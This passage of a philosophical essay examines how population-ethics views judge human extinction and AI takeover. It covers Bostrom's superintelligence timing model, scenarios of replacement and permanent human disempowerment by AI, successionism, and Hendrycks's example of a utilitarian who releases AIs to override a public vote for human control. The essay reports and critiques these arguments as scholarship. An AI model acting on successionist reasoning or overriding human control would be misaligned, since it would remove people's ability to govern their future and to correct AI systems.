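Thomas also sketches a complete theory. To compare two outcomes, we add up the effects on the people who exist in both, and then compare the welfare of those who exist in only one, as far as their numbers match. Any people left over in the larger population count only if their lives would be bad. When the outcomes are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected welfare. This theory gives us no reason to create good future lives, but it does give us a reason to prevent bad ones, so the asymmetry doesn't make the distant future irrelevant. Thomas thinks that a great many views would support efforts to reduce the number of bad future lives and to make those lives less bad.

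His theory is "hard", meaning that we may not create happy people if doing so leaves those who exist anyway worse off, even slightly. Thornley reports a case that makes this difficult to accept. Suppose there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of a scratched finger. Leaving aside values other than welfare, a hard view forbids the scratch, however many wonderful lives depend on it. A "soft" view permits the scratch but doesn't require it.

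### The contractualist version

Some philosophers reach a similar position without ranking outcomes. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' reasons count, so nobody can reject a principle merely because it would lead to a worse world. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that never being created gives nobody a reason to reject a principle, since a person who never exists bears no burden. She adds that existence is a condition for having interests, not an interest itself. On her view, causing extinction is still wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early.

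Beard and Kaczmarek answer with an idea from Parfit's last paper, that a happy life can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them than never existing. If so, we can fail to benefit possible people without burdening them, and Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason for a contractualist to count only burdens. They add that a person with an awful life could surely complain about having been created, so what is at stake in being created can matter morally.

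Finneron-Burns also worries that if possible people had claims on us, nearly every act would be wrong, because almost everything we do prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that these claims could be weaker than those of existing people. They concede that their arguments don't force a contractualist to accept such claims. Their reply shows that a contractualist could count the generations that extinction would prevent, but it gives someone who already rejects these claims little reason to do so.

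### What the deaths alone are worth

Someone who holds any of these views can condemn a violent extinction for the deaths involved. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even if we give no weight to later generations.

Preventing the deaths of people alive now can by itself justify a great deal of spending. Carl Shulman and Thornley have argued, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. Roughly, if a government has 330 million citizens and will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, it should pay up to $3.3 trillion to reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

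But person-affecting views do not support long shots at preventing extinction. In another of Thornley's examples, a donor can spend $4,500 either on saving a child from malaria or on raising humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10^16). If survival would lead to 10^17 good lives, the second option is worth ten lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it is worth less than a millionth of a life, and it would have to reduce the risk by about one in eight billion to match the malaria donation.

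### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

If only present people count, the risk that AI kills them must be weighed against everything else that will kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might cause extinction but might also cure ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years.

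Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. If quality of life also doubled, in addition to the 20 extra years of life, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

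These limits assume that the only alternative is never to launch, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while a fortieth of the people now alive die each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by roughly a fortieth of its current value. With a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

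| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 50% | 700 years |
| 5% | after 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 20% | after 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 years |
| 50% | after 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 years |

Delays are short if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Even in the second row, people would accept almost a one-in-three chance of extinction. In "Astronomical Waste", by contrast, Bostrom thought that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years.

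The assumed death rate exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A fortieth of eight billion is 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people's risk of dying is highest towards the end of that time. At the current death rate, some waiting would be worthwhile even in the first row.

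Bostrom adds that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and that allowing for this caution makes longer waits optimal. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, which favours developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

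One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the first is worse, since the second leaves 240 million survivors who could rebuild. This is Parfit's comparison again, with L set to zero. Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure is only about when life expectancy rises, not about what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives.

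The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model ignores what present people want. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks that launching superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The objection about preferences counts against the model even on a person-affecting view, because if people now alive want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish as well as shorten their lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives and friends, but only those who already exist.

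Häggström worries that policymakers will treat the model's results as advice. Bostrom has since said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. If so, the best time to launch depends heavily on the view's other parts, since even a small weight on future generations could justify a much longer wait.

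## Replacement and permanent disempowerment by AI

An asteroid that killed everyone would probably end civilization on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilization of their own. This outcome, in which humans die out and AIs carry on, is called *replacement*. AI could also cause *permanent disempowerment*, in which humans survive but irreversibly lose control of their future. Parfit's comparison covers neither case, because nobody takes humanity's place in his worst outcome and humans still run the world in the other two.

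### Who counts as human

The definition of existential risk can determine, without further argument, whether replacement by AI counts as one. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to ruin for good most of what it could have become. AIs built on Earth arguably are Earth-originating intelligent life, so if they killed all humans and then flourished, Bostrom's definition might not apply. Greaves instead refers to losing much of the expected value of *humanity*, but she would not be concerned merely because our descendants had evolved into another species. Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, which, taken literally, could include the AIs that killed us.

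In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli compares these definitions and asks for one broad enough to include our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs. The answer may depend on what kind of thing a person is. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism, so no AI could be one of us. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind, so a sufficiently similar AI might qualify. Mogensen imagines a future that many people would hesitate to call extinction, in which there are no human organisms but billions of minds copied from human brains live in virtual bodies much like ours.

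Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is will ask how closely future beings resemble us, while someone who cares about the values that govern the future will ask whether each change in those values happened for good reasons, however strange the result. Finneron-Burns also observes in *'Humanity'* that many people build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. We can avoid this by using "human" for members of *Homo sapiens* and asking separately what else would be lost.

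### Four outcomes

Suppose that AI takes permanent control of the world. The table ranks four possible results, assuming that the AIs in B and D all have good lives and that people are equally comfortable in C and D.

| Outcome | Total view | Presentism | Procreation asymmetry | Valuing humanity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. All humans die and no sentient AI follows | Last | Joint last | Joint last | Joint last |
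| B. All humans die and AIs flourish | First or second | Joint last | Joint last | Joint last, unless AIs count as heirs |
| C. Humans live comfortably without control, and AIs use the cosmos for nothing of value | Third | Joint first | Joint first | Joint first, if survival without control is enough |
| D. Humans live comfortably without control and AIs flourish | First or second | Joint first | Joint first | Joint first, on the same condition |

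The total view and presentism imply opposite rankings of B and C. Suppose the humans in C have 500 trillion descendants, which is Sagan's figure, and B contains 10^58 AIs, which is Bostrom's figure for the reachable universe. If all these lives are equally good, B contains about 2 × 10^43 times as much future welfare as C, so B is far better on the total view, and the eight billion early deaths barely change the total. A presentist counts only those deaths and therefore considers C far better.

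This could affect what people try to build. A safeguard might guarantee that an AI will spare humanity but also prevent it from ever creating another mind. If it turned B into C, a presentist would be delighted, while a defender of the total view would think it the worst mistake in history.

On the asymmetry, the happiness of the AIs in B is no reason to create them. If some of them were miserable, though, their misery would count against B, which could then be worse than A. The same applies to D and C. (On Thomas's version, the happiness of the other AIs could still justify accepting some misery.)

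C counts as a near-total loss only when compared with a future in which humanity spreads through space, because its 500 trillion comfortable lives are almost nothing next to the 10^58 possible in such a future. Someone who expected humanity to stay on Earth would see little welfare missing from C. "Existential catastrophe" can therefore refer both to the death of everyone and to an outcome in which everyone is comfortable for ten million years.

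B and D are nearly equal on the total view, but humans use resources. If AIs could turn those resources into more welfare than humans do, B would be slightly better.

### Whether AI successors would waste the future

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and ethics, argued that the usual case for delaying AI is not really utilitarian. Its supporters start from Bostrom's claim that safety matters far more than speed, and add that delay would give researchers time to make AI safe. Barnett objects that this treats an AI takeover like an asteroid impact, even though much or all of the future's value might survive if AIs carried on civilization. A utilitarian who wants delay therefore needs evidence that an AI civilization would contain less welfare than a human one, and Barnett has seen little. He suspects that many supporters of delay simply prefer their own species.

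He agrees that the deaths of everyone now alive would be a disaster, but he thinks concern for them favours developing AI quickly. If AI could prevent the deaths that would otherwise occur, a ten-year pause would result in the deaths of about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population. Lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would save only 1% of the population in expectation. As in Bostrom's timing model, the result depends on the inputs. A pause that cut the risk by ten percentage points would save more people in expectation than would die because of it, and the estimate of 680 million assumes that the new medicine would work from the first day.

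Barnett's argument about the long-term future has drawn several replies:

- AIs may not be conscious, in which case their civilization would contain no welfare at all.
- They may be conscious and have bad lives.
- They may pursue worthless goals. Even an economy full of sentient AIs might devote little of its computing power to anything that makes lives go well.

Critics add that the next human generation will share our genes and culture, so its values will resemble ours more closely than an AI's would. Barnett answers that AIs will learn from human data, and that if we know little about their values, we can't assume they will be worse.

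For a rough calculation, let r be the expected value of an AI-run future divided by that of a human-run future. Assuming a billion years of steady value, as before, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future's value. If the delay also makes a takeover one percentage point less likely, it gains 0.01 × (1 − r). The delay is then worthwhile as long as r is below 0.999999, so Barnett has to show that r is at least that high, not just that AIs would do nearly as well as humans.

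The value of r could be higher, since AIs might be far happier than we are. But if there is an even chance that AIs would feel nothing, a future with AIs that do feel would have to be twice as good as a human one for r to reach 1. Humans who stayed in control could also decide to create happy AIs, and they would at least be trying to make those lives good. A utilitarian who hopes for flourishing AIs therefore still has reason to care who designs them. Barnett is right that this needs evidence, and he accepts that someone could construct a utilitarian case for delay.

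### Hendrycks's charge and Eigenism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worries more that people will follow utilitarianism than that they will misapply it. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that the total view could imply that we should replace humans with AIs. If AIs could get more happiness than humans out of the same resources, they would be like Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being so good at turning resources into welfare that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

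Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks doubts that utilitarians would protect even this share if they had to choose. He imagines a public that votes to keep humans in charge, and a utilitarian who releases AIs to override the vote because human control would prevent too much future happiness.

Hendrycks is right about the theory, as the near tie between B and D shows. Utilitarians can reply that a misaligned AI would not be trying to maximize anyone's welfare, and that doubts about AI consciousness favour keeping humans in control, but both replies depend on facts that could change. Others object that he treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, when slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartial ethics unwelcome. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews three books that argue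 for wider moral concern. Each author stops short of radically lowering humanity's priority, but the reviewer suspects that their arguments may require it.

Hendrycks's alternative is to weight welfare by connection. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should maximize

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ,

where w is each being's welfare and c is its connectedness to the agent. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's "pattern" of memories, values and relationships the other being carries. If several beings carry the same piece, they split the credit for it. A community has a pattern too, made up of things like its laws and shared history.

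Suppose that a community consists of 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each. Nine-tenths of its pattern is its own history, and one-tenth is general knowledge that any AI would share. A million AIs arrive, who carry only the general part:

| Population | Value if each AI has a welfare of 1 | Value if each AI has a welfare of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 10 |
| People and AIs | 9.1 | 109 |
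| AIs only | 0.1 | 100 |

In the first column, adding the AIs makes things slightly worse and replacing the people is a disaster, however many AIs there are. This is how Hendrycks avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In the second column, keeping the people is still best, but if we must choose between the people and blissful AIs, choosing the AIs is better. Hendrycks suggests filtering out general knowledge that everyone shares. The smaller the shared part, the happier the AIs must be to outweigh the people, but unless it is zero, a sufficiently happy utility monster still outweighs them.

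A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog raises other problems in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. If everyone is miserable, adding people who are slightly less miserable counts as an improvement, because they take a share of the credit. If someone is being tortured, creating a million tortured copies makes things almost no worse. Both results follow from splitting the credit, which also stops large numbers of barely happy AIs from outweighing a human community. The average view has similar problems for a similar reason.

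### Successors and transformed humans

*Successionism* is a recent name for the belief that AIs should replace humans. An essay in AI Frontiers distinguishes utilitarian successionists from accelerationists, who want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use instead of welfare. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AIs would be fitter to survive.

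Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term draws attention to only one way of ending the species. Some people who reject a takeover by independent AIs still want humans to turn themselves into digital "posthumans". Torres distinguishes the *coexistence view*, on which ordinary humans would live alongside these posthumans, from the *replacement view*, on which they would not. Torres thinks coexistence is unrealistic, because posthumans would have no use for people who take up resources. This is a prediction about the motives of beings that don't exist yet, so neither it nor its denial deserves much confidence.

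On the total view, it makes no difference whether happy digital minds used to be human, but for a presentist it may matter a great deal. If everyone alive chose to have their mind copied into a computer and their body destroyed, a presentist who accepts the psychological approach to personal identity might conclude that nobody had died, while one who accepts animalism would conclude that about eight billion people had.

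Replacement could also happen slowly. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies may persuade policymakers to grant AIs moral standing, which would provide an excuse for putting human needs second. If trillions of AIs each counted as much as a person, their interests could easily outweigh those of eight billion humans. Torres's warning is about the consequences of holding these views, and is not evidence that they are false.

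### Reasons to preserve humanity itself

Replacing humans with AIs is hard to object to if only welfare counts. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten AIs, each with 100 times that human's welfare. *Beneficent Replacement* is the principle that swapping the human for the ten AIs makes the world better. If every such swap is an improvement, a world with no humans is best. Hong is comparing possible future populations, so nobody has to be killed. The swap is an improvement on the total and average views, and on any critical-level view whose level is not above the AIs' welfare. On a strict person-affecting view it is not an improvement, since nobody is better off, but it is not worse either, because the two populations are incomparable.

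Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off *groups*. He applies a function g to the total welfare of each group and then adds the results, where g rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. The best division of resources depends on the choice of g:

| How g rises | AIs' efficiency compared with humans | Humans' best share |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Square root | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
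| Logarithm | 1,000 times | about 50% |

The split in the second row is the one Hendrycks finds so revealing, and here it comes from a theory designed to protect humanity. Hong's approach shows that someone who counts only welfare can oppose complete replacement, but it barely constrains how large humanity's share should be. It also depends on treating humans and AIs as separate groups. If they form a single group, the standard arguments for replacement apply again.

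Other philosophers think that humanity's value is more than a sum of welfare. Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), compares humanity to great works of art and wonders of nature, which are valuable for their own sake. Destroying a painting to make room for a better one is not a proper response to its value. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that earlier generations made grave sacrifices for their successors, and that these sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

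In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's disappearance would be a greater threat than our own deaths to our ability to value other things. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that nobody will live to benefit from. AI successors would help only in part, because they might finish our mathematics but would have no use for a cure for cancer.

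Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones like these, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity any value beyond the welfare of future people. The argument starts with two futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and one in which every life is barely not worth living. The first is presumably better than extinction and the second worse. The first can be turned into the second by making one life after another slightly bad. If there are 1,000 lives, each worth either 1 or −1, total welfare becomes negative once fewer than 500 are good. But if humanity's existence is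 worth an extra 100, survival is better than extinction even with 451 good lives and 549 bad ones, because humanity's value makes up for the surplus of suffering. Defenders of this extra value could say that it disappears whenever total welfare is negative, but Fanciullo thinks such a restriction would be arbitrary.

The objection has some force, but a defender could accept the result. If humanity's value could never outweigh even a small loss of welfare, that value would be small. The conflict also does not arise in C or D, where people have comfortable lives. Fanciullo's preferred view also has a drawback. If only the welfare of future lives matters, and AIs have lives too, then B is better than C.

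### Comfort without control

The people in C and D are comfortable, but disempowerment may still make them worse off. If welfare consists only of happiness, they are worse off only if disempowerment makes them less happy. If it consists of fulfilled desires, those who want to govern themselves are worse off, even if they never find out that they don't. If it includes objective goods, autonomy may be one of them. So a presentist could think C is much better than B but worse than a future under human control. The loss might be small for any one person, since most people today have almost no influence on history and many live well.

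The loss might instead belong to the community. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. He thinks this would be a betrayal, because officials hold their powers in trust for a particular community. This explains why it is wrong for a government to sacrifice its citizens, but an AI could in principle be a faithful trustee.

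He also discusses Nietzsche's "Last Men", who are safe, satisfied and interchangeable, and says the problem with them is their redundancy. This doesn't explain what is bad about losing self-government either, because people can have or lack the power to govern themselves whether they are varied or all alike.

The value of making decisions may offer a better explanation. In a paper announced by Queen's University, Owen Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. If it does, people who no longer decide anything important have lost part of what made their survival matter. The loss would not be complete, because they could still raise children, write novels and argue about philosophy. Herman Cappelen and his co-authors go much further and count a loss of autonomy as one way for humanity not to survive. That puts C in the same category as A, though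 nearly everyone alive would care a great deal about the difference between them.

A generation might also vote to hand over control to AI. This would answer the complaint that AI had seized power, but a permanent handover would also bind later generations, who had no vote.

Control is also valuable as protection. If there is a 1% chance each century that the AIs stop providing for humans, the comfort in C lasts 100 centuries on average, not ten million years, and nobody can extend it. Bad human governments do great harm, but people can sometimes remove them. To find out whether self-government matters apart from this protection, we have to imagine AIs that are certain to stay kind forever, and our reactions to such a remote case are weak evidence.
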